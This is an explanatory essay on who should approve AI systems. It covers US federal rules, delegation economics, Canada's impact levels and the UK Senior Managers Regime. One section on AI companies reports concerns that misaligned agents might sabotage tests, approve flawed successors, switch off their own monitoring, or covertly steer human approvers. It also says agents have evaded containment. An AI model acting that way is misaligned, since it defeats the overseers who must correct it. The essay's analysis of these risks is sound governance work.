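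The decision can be difficult. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (the government's human resources agency), Kupor (2026) advises that a system that screens job applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reads the application and justifies the decision from it. If officials simply ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the system as high-impact, whatever its procedures require. So whoever classifies the system has to predict how carefully other people will check its work. Kupor's model form does at least commit the agency to revisit the classification if an audit shows that officials are not checking as described.

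Keeping a power at the top doesn't guarantee that the person who holds it will use it well. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Critics interviewed for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) were not reassured. One of them, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Moving the power to a lower level would not add the checks he says are missing.

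### Who signs in practice

Agencies have interpreted "the lowest appropriate level" very differently. At OPM, a board chaired by the agency's director reviews impact assessments, approves each system's move to the next stage of development and considers requests for waivers. At Treasury, bureaus and departmental offices identify and assess AI risks, and their officials then oversee high-impact uses jointly with a central board. The Federal Trade Commission plans to send every new use to a data and AI board. If that board finds a risk to safety or rights, the commission's risk management boards approve the plan for dealing with it. Treasury comes closest to what OMB described, while OPM still sends ordinary decisions to the top of the agency.

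Agencies had to publish these compliance plans by 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 of them and found that most put the Chief AI Officer in charge of tracking high-impact uses. Almost all described a waiver process, but none mentioned a waiver the agency had granted. The National Law Review reports that the Chief AI Officer of the National Archives may grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

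Agencies then had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the systems concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA reported proper guardrails for its only high-impact use, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

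Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, since the systems at Energy were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services had marked only two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact, but could not tell whether the department had misclassified any. Energy's Chief AI Officer also issued a rare waiver, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

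*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the 2025 inventories that OMB combined, gives the wider picture.

| AI systems in the combined inventory | Number |
|---|---|
| All reported systems | 3,611 |
| In a presumed high-impact category, but judged not high-impact | 110 |
| High-impact | 445 |
| High-impact, independent review established | 37 |
| High-impact, independent review in progress | 90 |
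| High-impact, no answer about independent review | 318 |

A missing answer does not prove that the agency skipped the review. Many of these systems were also not yet in use, so their agencies still had time to finish the work. The tally covers eight safeguards, from testing to public consultation, but the rank of the person who accepted the risk is not among them. These figures therefore cannot show how far down the authority has gone, or whether junior officials accept risks more wisely than senior ones. (Experiments and field studies on how well subordinates judge AI recommendations are a better guide to the second question.)

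### The economic theory of delegation

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1970s. A principal has the authority to decide, but only her agent can see the facts, and he wants a slightly different outcome. Economists ask how much freedom she should give him if she cannot pay him to be impartial.

Bengt Holmström proposed that the principal choose a set of permitted decisions and let the agent pick from it. According to Alonso and Matouschek, in *Optimal delegation* (2008), he proved that a best set exists but did not work out what it looks like. Melumad and Shibano worked it out in 1991 for a special case, which has become the standard example. Alonso and Matouschek solved the problem much more generally. They showed that when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough, the principal should permit every decision within a single range.

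In the standard example, the principal is the senior approver and the agent is her delegate. The right amount to approve, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the delegate knows it. If the delegate approves an amount *y*, the senior approver's loss is (*y* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. His loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)², so he always wants to approve *b* more than the right amount.

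If she doesn't delegate, the best she can do is approve ½ every time, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates without a limit, he always approves *b* too much, and her expected loss is *b*². For *b* = 0.1 that is 0.01, so even unlimited delegation removes 88% of the loss.

She can do slightly better with a cap, *c*. The delegate then approves θ + *b* whenever that is below the cap, and exactly *c* otherwise. Her expected loss becomes:

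*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

The first term covers the cases where the cap makes no difference and he overshoots by *b*. The second covers the cases where he approves *c*. As she raises the cap, the expected loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. With that cap, the expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087 for *b* = 0.1.

| Delegate's bias, *b* | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with no delegation |
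|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the delegate's bias is small, delegating without a cap gives nearly all the benefit. At a bias of 0.3, delegating without a cap is worse than not delegating, but delegating with a cap is better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the delegate always approves the maximum of 0.5, which the senior approver would have chosen without him, so she gains nothing from his knowledge.

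### Why a cap suits a generous delegate

Suppose the claims in one category are worth anything up to £10,000, and a kind-hearted team leader adds £1,000 to each. The best cap on his payments is £9,000. He still pays £6,000 on a claim worth £5,000, but he overpays a claim worth £8,500 by only £500. He also underpays claims worth more than £9,000, by up to £1,000. The cap affects claims worth between £8,000 and £10,000, which average £9,000, so overpayments and underpayments in that range balance out.

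A minimum payment would not help, because it could only raise his payments on small claims, which he already overpays. A cap well below £9,000 would underpay too many claims that he had rightly judged to be large. If the head of claims deducted £1,000 from whatever he proposed, he would add £2,000 once he noticed.

Alonso and Matouschek assume a bias of this kind because many managers like to build empires and so invest more than the owners want. The answer is reversed for a delegate with the opposite bias. If a team leader tends to pay £1,000 too little, the head of claims needs to set a minimum payment or require the team leader to escalate reductions and refusals. A cap would only make the team leader's largest underpayments worse.

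The model also requires the senior approver to keep her word. When the team leader proposes £6,000, the head of claims can work out that the claim is worth £5,000, and she will be tempted to correct the figure. If she does this regularly, he will stop giving her honest figures. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the published version of their earlier paper, studies a principal who can only partly commit herself. It finds that when the agent's bias is small, it is still best to let him make any decision below a threshold. The head of claims remains responsible for the results and can overrule the team leader, but she will lose much of the benefit of delegating if she does so often. She would do better to review his decisions in batches and change his limits if she doesn't like what she finds.

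### What the model leaves out

In the model, nobody can investigate, but in a claims office the head of claims can open an escalated file, call the surveyor and find out what the damage is worth. This makes a limit more useful than it is in the model, because she can pay an escalated claim worth £10,000 in full. Escalated claims also take up her time, and the model leaves out the effect of a queue. An insurer whose head of claims has a long backlog might therefore set the limit higher than one whose head of claims has time to spare.

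A more serious omission is that the model leaves out the delegate's mistakes about the facts. Suppose the team leader also makes random errors, typically of £2,000 in either direction. Without a cap, the expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05, because the average squared error is added to the squared bias. That is still better than not delegating. Once his errors are typically larger than about £2,700, the head of claims would lose less by paying £5,000 on every claim. The case for delegating therefore depends heavily on the delegate's judgement, and a team leader who copies a faulty AI recommendation has no better information than the software.

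The model also treats each decision separately. If the AI system misreads a common type of invoice, all eight team leaders may make the same mistake hundreds of times, with every payment below the cap.

Risk acceptance under M-25-21 is even harder to fit into the model, because it is usually a yes-or-no decision with no amount to cap. OMB would have the programme manager sign. She is well informed but probably biased towards approval, because she gains if a new system clears her backlog, while the applicants suffer most of the harm if it wrongly refuses them. OMB does require her to read the independent reviewer's comments, and she cannot waive the review herself. But M-25-21 does not require the official who decides whether a system is high-impact to be independent of the project. A manager in a hurry could therefore classify her own system as low-impact, and no independent reviewer would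 have to see it unless the Chief AI Officer reversed her decision.

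## The view that the gravest approvals must stay with named senior people

People who distrust this kind of delegation want a list of decisions that only a named senior person or body may make. Supporters of delegation don't entirely reject such a list, and the two sides disagree mostly about how long it should be. Even M-25-21, which moves risk acceptance to lower-level officials, leaves waivers with the Chief AI Officer.

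### When delay costs less than error

Suppose the insurer's head of data wants to launch a system that recommends refusing claims, and the board needs a month to consider it, a delay that costs £100,000 in handlers' time. A faulty system would wrongly refuse thousands of claims before anyone noticed, at a cost of £10 million. If there is a 5% chance that the head of data would launch a faulty system and a 3% chance that the board would, the board's review saves an average of £200,000, twice the cost of the delay. For a tool that sorts post, where a fault might cost £50,000, the same review would save only £1,000.

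More generally, let *H* be the harm from a faulty system, *D* the cost of the delay, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the chances that the delegate and the senior approver would launch a faulty system. Reserving the decision is worthwhile when:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H* > *D*

When *H* is very large, the senior approver needs to be only slightly better than the delegate to justify keeping the approval. *H* is larger when the harm is irreversible, because correcting the mistake later doesn't reduce the damage. A permanent injury is irreversible in this way, whereas the board can end a delay at any time.

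The argument is weakest when board members sign the papers unread. They are then no better than the head of data at catching faults, so the left side of the formula is zero, however grave the harm, and the delay gains the insurer nothing. This could even be worse than delegating, if the head of data checks less carefully because he expects the board to find any problems. A reserved list therefore has to be short enough for senior people to read what reaches them.

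Delay can also be dangerous. A hospital that takes a month to approve a stroke-detection tool may lose patients the tool would have helped. Decisions reserved for senior people therefore need a deadline and a named deputy, just as team leaders' decisions do.

Another argument for reserving a decision for the head of the organisation is that it ensures she knows about it. A chief executive who delegates every system approval may first hear of a dangerous system from a journalist. If she has to sign, she learns of the risk while she can still refuse it, and she cannot plausibly deny later that she knew. She may also notice that three departments are about to rely on the same supplier, which none of their managers could see. It is also easier for her to refuse than it is for a programme manager.

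### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government links the approver's rank to the harm a system could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, each system has an impact level from I to IV. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, and a deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department. The 2024 text of the directive set these requirements:

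| Level | Likely effects | Human part in each decision | Outside review of the system | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required | None | None required |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | None required | At least one expert | None required |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head |
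| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As at level III | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

(A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.)

At level IV, ministers decide whether to approve the system. The head of a department cannot approve it alone, even if she understands it better than anyone in the cabinet.

Under the 2024 text, an assistant deputy minister, one rank below the deputy head, was normally responsible for completing the impact assessment, but nobody had to approve a level I or II system before it went into use. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve these systems, and left the approvers at levels III and IV unchanged. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*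 (2024) also recommended that this official approve the assessment itself and sign a report confirming compliance. If the deputy head gave the job to someone else, that person would have to be a senior official.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, one aim was to "strengthen senior-level accountability". Departments must now approve their impact assessments as well as review and update them, so at least that part of the proposal was adopted. The government's summary of the amendments doesn't list the approvers for each level, so it doesn't confirm that assistant deputy ministers now approve level I and II systems, as proposed. The table is reliable only for the rules before the amendment.

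### How a questionnaire produces a level

Departments work out the level with a questionnaire, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's impact on people and the environment account for 52 points, and questions about its data for 55. The other 62 come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

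Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, privacy protection and audit trails. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level. Level I runs up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%.

The deduction can change who has to approve a system. A risk score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, puts a system at level III. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to level II. Under the 2024 table, the department would then need neither the deputy head's approval nor a human final decision. Good safeguards make mistakes less likely and easier to find, but some harms can't be reversed even when an audit trail reveals the mistake.

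A more basic problem is that the points are added together, so the gravest possible effects do not guarantee a high level. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is level II, though no real system would score zero on everything else. The claims delegation avoided this problem by treating risk as a separate limit. Canada could similarly set a minimum level, so that any system that could cause very severe and irreversible harm would start at level IV, whatever the other answers.

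The Secretariat also tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a team that knows little about its system's effects could receive a lower level than a team that has investigated them.

### Scoring an assistant for pay cases

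Canada's federal government has a large backlog of pay problems, many of them connected with its Phoenix pay system. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs the pay service, designed an AI assistant for the staff who work through the backlog, starting with cases more than a year old. The assistant compares an employee's records with the pay rules, summarises the case and recommends what to do. A compensation agent then decides. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* includes these answers:

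| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The project is under intense public scrutiny or faces frequent litigation | 3 |
| The clients are particularly vulnerable | 3 |
| The stakes are not very high | 0 |
| The project needs new policy authority | 2 |
| The system supports an officer, who makes the decision | 2 |
| The system's assessments require judgement or discretion | 4 |
| The effects are likely reversible | 2 |
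| The effects are most likely brief | 1 |
| Moderate impact on health and well-being | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, dignity and privacy, economic interests or the environment (1 point each) | 4 |

These answers come to 23 points. The assistant's full risk score was 54, and most of the other 31 points presumably came from questions about its data. The department used an older questionnaire, with maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to an earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It earned 38 mitigation points, or 83%, and so qualified for the deduction, which reduced the risk score to 46. That is 37% of the maximum, which put the assistant at level II. Nobody had to approve it before it went into operation.

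Some of the department's reasons are hard to accept. It justified its answer of "little to no impact" on people's economic interests by citing savings and faster processing. But another mistake could have more than a little impact on a public servant who has already waited more than a year for the right pay. For health and well-being, the department based its answer on how much happier compensation agents would be without repetitive work, which is a benefit to staff and doesn't address the risk to people awaiting their pay.

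A system can be under-graded this way without anyone lying. The department's data modernisation team filled in the form for a data modernisation project, and naturally thought about what the project was for. Their answers probably didn't affect the level in this case, because the assistant was about 20 points short of level III and a harsher answer about economic interests would not have raised it that far. Near a boundary, though, one such answer could determine whether the deputy head hears about a system.

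Staff may deliberately grade risk too low if a high grade means months of waiting, as opponents of reserved decisions argue. The senior approver can guard against this without giving up the decision by having someone outside the project set the grade. Canada publishes the assessment answers, which at least lets outsiders challenge them, and requires expert review from level II up, but not at level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records that one level I system, a workload tool for employment insurance, scored 30 and needed no approval to operate. For a system like that, the published form may be the only way for outsiders to notice a mistake in the grade.

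### Military hazards and information security

The US military has linked risk to rank for much longer. Under MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 standard for system safety, engineers grade every hazard in a weapon, vehicle or other system by severity, from negligible to catastrophic (which includes death), and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high.

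Under the standard, the Defense Department's acquisition policy determined who could accept each risk. A programme manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to the programme executive officer, who oversaw a group of programmes, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official in a military service. The designated official had to accept the risk before the system exposed anyone to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users also had to agree formally.

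This matrix handles severe harm better than Canada's points do. A hazard that could kill someone is a medium risk even if it is improbable, a serious risk if its probability is "remote", and a high risk if it is "occasional". Good answers about paperwork cannot lower that grade. Once a risk reaches the serious level, the users' agreement also helps against under-grading, because users have good reason to question a low estimate.

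But an engineer who calls a deadly hazard "remote" instead of "occasional" sends the decision to a lower-ranking approver, and that estimate may be little more than a guess. This is a particular problem for software, which often has no useful failure rate. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over the hazard. Software that acts alone needs more thorough analysis and testing than software that only informs a person. The same approach suits AI systems, since nobody can confidently estimate how often one will fail on cases unlike any it has seen.

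The approval process for US federal information systems shows one way to relieve overloaded senior officials. Under Special Publication 800-37 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior authorising official accepts the risk of operating each system and may appoint a representative to coordinate the work, deal with the system's owners and prepare the papers. The representative can do almost everything for the official, but cannot make the authorisation decision or sign the document that records it.

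The insurer's board could work the same way. Its staff would test the claims system, collect objections and draft conditions for its use, so the board could review the result in an hour rather than spend a month examining the evidence. Whoever prepares the papers has great influence, since a favorable summary can hide alarming test results. NIST's approach gives some protection because the official also receives the assessors' report and a plan for fixing the weaknesses they found. The insurer's board should likewise insist on seeing the unresolved problems in the testers' own words.

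### Reserved decisions at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models face a severe form of this problem, because a decision to train or release a model can affect millions of people and the company may be unable to reverse the consequences. Their published safety frameworks have reserved some of these decisions for senior people, with varying strictness.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether the safeguards for a more dangerous model were good enough. If they chose to go ahead with training or deployment, they had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework made the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designated, responsible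 for deciding whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk. Because the chief executive could delegate the decision, the framework did not strictly reserve it for a named senior person. An internal safety group advised on the decision, and the board could reverse it.

Senior people still made the main go/no-go decisions in November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. "Handoff" is the report's term for the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic and lead about a quarter of its research and development. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start letting agents authorise consequential decisions too, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model, or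 weakening the oversight of other agents.

They worry that mistakes could compound. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might approve a successor with the same fault and weak safeguards. If agents had also sabotaged the tests of that successor, the people in charge might not find out. An early mistake could then spread through several generations of models, which makes *H* in the formula very large.

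Waiting for people also causes large delays. Anthropic has reported that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, and a company that waits may fall behind its competitors. But this is a better reason to delegate ordinary work than to delegate the gravest decisions. A company rarely decides whether to release a new model, so keeping those decisions with named people would add very little to its agents' waiting time if the company let them get on with the rest.

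Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate to AI agents, which is currently unclear. In a share-offering document filed in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not specify them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a US government body could draw up a common list. Besides training and deployment, the list might cover choosing a partly trained model as the basis for further work, pausing development on safety grounds, and retiring old models.

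Their proposal reserves decisions for *humans*, which is weaker than reserving them for named senior people. A company could comply by having a junior engineer approve every training run. To ensure that the company's head knows of the gravest risks, the list would also have to state which office decides each item, as Canada's table did.

A human signature may also mean little if an AI agent wrote the proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. That figure is high enough to cause concern, although it does not alone show how many would have chosen the same option without the agent. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies slip deliberately flawed proposals in among real ones and report how many the human approvers overrule.

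This would test directly whether senior people read what they sign, but it suits frequent decisions better than rare ones. Suppose a chief executive receives four flawed proposals a year and overrules three. Someone who catches only half of all flawed proposals would do at least that well in 31% of years, so the result is weak evidence about her judgement. A company could learn more by testing the staff who prepare her papers, who see many more proposals, and by using her few failures to find out what the papers left out.

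Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them, and automatic filters block only the actions that someone has defined as risky. Similarly, the reports would cover only decisions on the company's reserved list. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a classification of AI research tasks that includes choosing experiments and committing large amounts of computing power, but not deciding to relax the monitoring of agents. If a company copied its reserved list from that classification, an agent that switched off its own monitoring would not have made a reserved decision, and the company would have no breach to report.

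## The view that a senior manager may delegate but stays personally answerable

A list of reserved decisions covers only those its drafters anticipated. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which applies to banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms, instead holds a named senior manager responsible. She may delegate widely, but she stays personally answerable for choosing a suitable delegate and overseeing the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these firms treat their customers, enforces the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

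Parliament created the regime after senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to a committee. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since December 2018.

The regime partly satisfies both of the views already described. A team leader can settle Mrs Jones's claim without a senior signature, but a senior manager still answers for how the claims office works and for hazards that nobody listed. If an AI agent switched off its own monitoring, for example, the senior manager in charge of that part of the business would have to explain why her controls allowed it.

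Personal answerability also gives a senior manager an incentive to delegate carefully. In the economic model of delegation, the senior approver already has that incentive because she suffers every loss herself. In a real insurer, customers and shareholders suffer most of the losses, so a manager could delegate carelessly with little harm to herself. If a run of bad settlements can end her career, she has a reason to read the monthly reports. The strength of that reason depends on how often regulators punish individuals and on whom people blame when a delegate gets something wrong.

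### Statements, the statutory duty and Conduct Rule 3

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. The firm sends the statement to the regulator when applying to have her approved, and must keep it up to date. If something goes wrong in claims, the FCA can look up who was in charge.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 adds a "duty of responsibility". The FCA can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, she was responsible at the time for managing the activity concerned, and she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The FCA has to prove all three points. Parliament first passed a version for banks that would have made the manager prove she had taken reasonable steps, but replaced it before it took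 effect.

Senior Manager Conduct Rule 3 (SC3) requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that she delegates to an appropriate person and oversees the delegated work effectively. Unlike the statutory duty, SC3 can be broken without a breach by the firm. A manager who ignored her delegates for a year could break it even if they decided every claim correctly.

A head of claims is not automatically a senior manager in this sense. In this example, the regulator has approved her, and her statement of responsibilities covers claims. If she reported to an approved chief operations officer, SC3 would apply to him instead, but she would still have duties as an ordinary manager. The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* lists failing to maintain an appropriate understanding of delegated work as one example of a manager's breach.

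More than one senior manager may have to answer for the same AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that widespread use of AI could engage many senior managers' duty of responsibility, and that a manager is unlikely to avoid it by blaming whoever runs IT or risk management. So the head of claims still answers for how her department used the claims system, even if a senior colleague approved it.

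### When delegation is unreasonable

Under the FCA's guidance on SC3, in section 4.2 of its code of conduct (COCON), a senior manager may delegate the investigation or management of an issue, or authority for part of the business, to people who report to her or to others. She needs good reason to think that the delegate is able to do the work and has enough time for it. In the FCA's example, a compliance department has only enough staff for everyday issues. Giving it a complex or unusual problem without first checking its capacity would be unreasonable, however able the staff are.

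Peter Hughes may decide up to 60 claims a week, which takes him ten hours at ten minutes a claim. If the head of claims raised the limit to 240 because the AI software made approval quick, he would need 40 hours to read them properly and would have no time left to run his team. She would then have no reasonable grounds to believe that he could judge all 240 claims, even though he could click "approve" on each one.

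The guidance leaves the form of the delegation fairly open. In a larger or more complex firm, clear delegation "may involve" writing down its scope and the reporting lines. But under the guidance on another rule, SC1, a senior manager should make staff's levels of authorisation clear to them, and levels that are confusing can be a breach. Under the same guidance, a manager who can't arrange suitable cover for a vacant post may need to limit or suspend the activity. An insurer that had lost both Hughes and his deputy might therefore have to send their claims elsewhere instead of letting an untested handler approve them.

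The FCA says a senior manager can delegate the resolution of an issue but "cannot delegate responsibility for it", which resembles the Scottish rule for Accountable Officers. After she delegates, she must obtain reports and question them where appropriate. If progress is slow or an explanation is unsatisfactory, she may have to challenge it, add staff, give the problem to someone else, bring in outside help or deal with it herself. Where the concerns are significant, she should act decisively, if necessary by suspending people or relieving them of some of their responsibilities.

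The FCA's examples of breaches include disregarding a part of the business after delegating it, failing to require adequate reports, and accepting implausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate. A manager can appear diligent and still commit the last of these if she asks what went wrong but files an implausible answer without checking it.

The guidance also protects managers who make honest mistakes, because the FCA accepts that hindsight will sometimes show a judgement to have been wrong. When a manager delegates, the FCA asks whether she considered the matter properly beforehand and reached a reasonable conclusion. It also takes account of the delegate's competence, seniority and past record. So a manager who relied on an experienced team leader with a clean record is in a better position than one who relied on a new recruit.

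### A run of low settlements

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 the supplier of the claims system issues a new list of building prices that leaves out scaffolding. The supplier calls this a routine data update, the software remains version 4.2, and nobody retests the system. From then on, its recommendations on about half of all roof claims are £900 too low. The team leaders accept them until 30 April, when a customer's surveyor works out the cause. By then the insurer has underpaid about 450 customers by a total of £405,000.

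FCA rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, so the firm may well have broken a requirement. The head of claims' statement of responsibilities covers claims. The remaining question under the statutory duty is whether she took reasonable steps, and an investigator would also want to know whether she complied with SC3.

An investigation would probably begin with January, before anything had gone wrong, and she would need to show why she chose each team leader. For Hughes, she could produce the signed delegation, his result in the test on version 4.2, his earlier record, and the calculation showing that he had enough time. If she had let someone start before taking the test, she would have trouble justifying it, even if that person would have passed easily.

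She would then have to show what she received and when. On Friday 5 March she gets these figures for roof claims:

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 200 | 300 |
| Recommendations changed | 18 | 9 |
| Complaints upheld | 2 | 9 |

She asks the team leaders about the complaints, and they blame the February storms. The storms explain the extra 100 claims but not all the upheld complaints, since 300 claims at January's rate would have produced three, not nine. The team leaders had also changed 3% of recommendations, down from 9%. They may have been checking less carefully because they were busy, or the software may have seemed better than it was.

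Under the FCA's guidance, she should test the explanation. She could pick ten of the 300 files at random and have an independent surveyor price the repairs. With half the settlements wrong, the chance that all ten would be correct is less than one in a thousand. The surveyor should be independent because a handler who used the supplier's price list would repeat its mistake and report no problems.

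A rarer fault would be much harder to find. If only six of the 300 settlements had been wrong, a random sample of ten files would have had an 18% chance of including one of them. For a 95% chance, she would have needed to check nearly 120 files, which would take about 20 hours at ten minutes each. It would be hard to call her unreasonable for missing such a fault in one month, especially if the reports showed no sign of it. The actual fault did show up in the reports, and checking ten files would have been enough.

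Suppose instead that the team leaders don't answer her by the deadline of Wednesday 10 March. The guidance doesn't set a number of days after which a reply is late, so she has to judge that from the possible harm. Customers are losing money every day, so a second polite reminder the following week would look weak. She should have someone else pull the files on Thursday, or do it herself.

Once the surveyor confirms the fault, the senior manager has to stop it affecting more claims. She could tell the team leaders to disregard the system's figures for roofs, or take roof claims back until the supplier corrects the list. Suspending Hughes would be harsh, because every team leader trusted the same prices. She would also need to reopen the February settlements and pay those customers what they are owed. A separate rule, SC4, requires senior managers to disclose information that the regulators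 would reasonably expect to be told, so she should make sure someone considers whether to tell the FCA.

If she does all this by the middle of March, the firm will have underpaid about 225 customers, half as many as it would have by the end of April. It may still have broken its obligations to them. Her own position is quite good, because she chose tested delegates, asked for useful figures and investigated when those figures looked wrong. If she instead accepts the story about the storms, the firm will underpay another 225 customers after she had the evidence to prevent it.

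An investigator could still argue that she should have had the system retested in February, as soon as the price list changed. She could answer that nobody retests software for a routine price update. COCON 4.2 doesn't settle which of them is right.

### The Mills Review and its five levels

In January 2026 the FCA began a review of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, led by Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five levels of autonomy according to the part a person still plays. The claims examples here are illustrative.

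| Level | Person's role | What the AI does | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps with a task on demand | Summarises the policy when Hughes asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works through the repair costs with him |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and recommends; the person guides it and decides | Recommends £3,200, and Hughes decides |
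| 4 | Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | Draws up the payment and letter for Hughes to release |
| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within set limits; the person monitors | Pays the claim, and Hughes sees the results later |

Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime still applies to AI, but that firms and regulators will have to work out how it operates as systems become more autonomous. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but many were considering how they would keep complying with it.

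SC3 is easiest to apply at the first three levels, where a person still decides. The head of claims chose Hughes, and she can examine how he reached a decision and compare his record with other people's. This is harder at level 4, where Mills points out that a firm relies more on how well it set the permissions and safeguards in advance. If the software has already written the letter and calculated the payment, Hughes may contribute very little, and an investigator can learn less from his test results about why a settlement was wrong. The head of claims would need evidence about the safeguards as well as about him.

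The boundary between levels 3 and 4 can also depend on the person using the system. A team leader who reads the plumber's report and works out his own figure is making the decision, while a colleague who glances at the same screen and releases the payment is only authorising it. The written delegation would be the same for both, so the head of claims can tell them apart only by looking at how they work.

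At level 5, nobody approves the individual case. Allianz's German pet insurance already works roughly this way, with software settling almost half of claims without a person. Mills sees deeper problems with accountability, audit and redress at this level, because people set the limits and look at the outcomes afterwards. In his foreword he writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

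COCON 4.2 shows one reason for the strain. Its guidance on SC3 refers to delegating to individuals, whether employees or outside contractors, and an AI system is neither. The FCA could still ask whether the senior manager controlled her business effectively, as SC1 requires. But the considerations that make a human delegate suitable are hard to apply to software. Hughes's five-year record is some evidence of how he will decide next month, whereas the claims system's record may belong to a version that the supplier has since replaced.

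Mills reports that more than half of the respondents to a 2026 industry survey were piloting or deploying AI agents, although most of these uses were limited and subject to human oversight. He expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks first and to keep stronger controls on valuable or important ones. A firm may require approval before an action, supervise the work as it happens, or review only the exceptions. A senior manager who wants to show that she took reasonable steps needs different evidence for each.

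### Reasonable steps when the model keeps changing

When the Bank of England and the FCA asked for views on AI in October 2022, respondents thought that existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime were enough to deal with its risks, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* a year later. This was before AI agents entered the discussion. At the FCA's later AI Sprint, participants discussed who is accountable for AI under the regime and wanted the FCA to explain how existing rules apply, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

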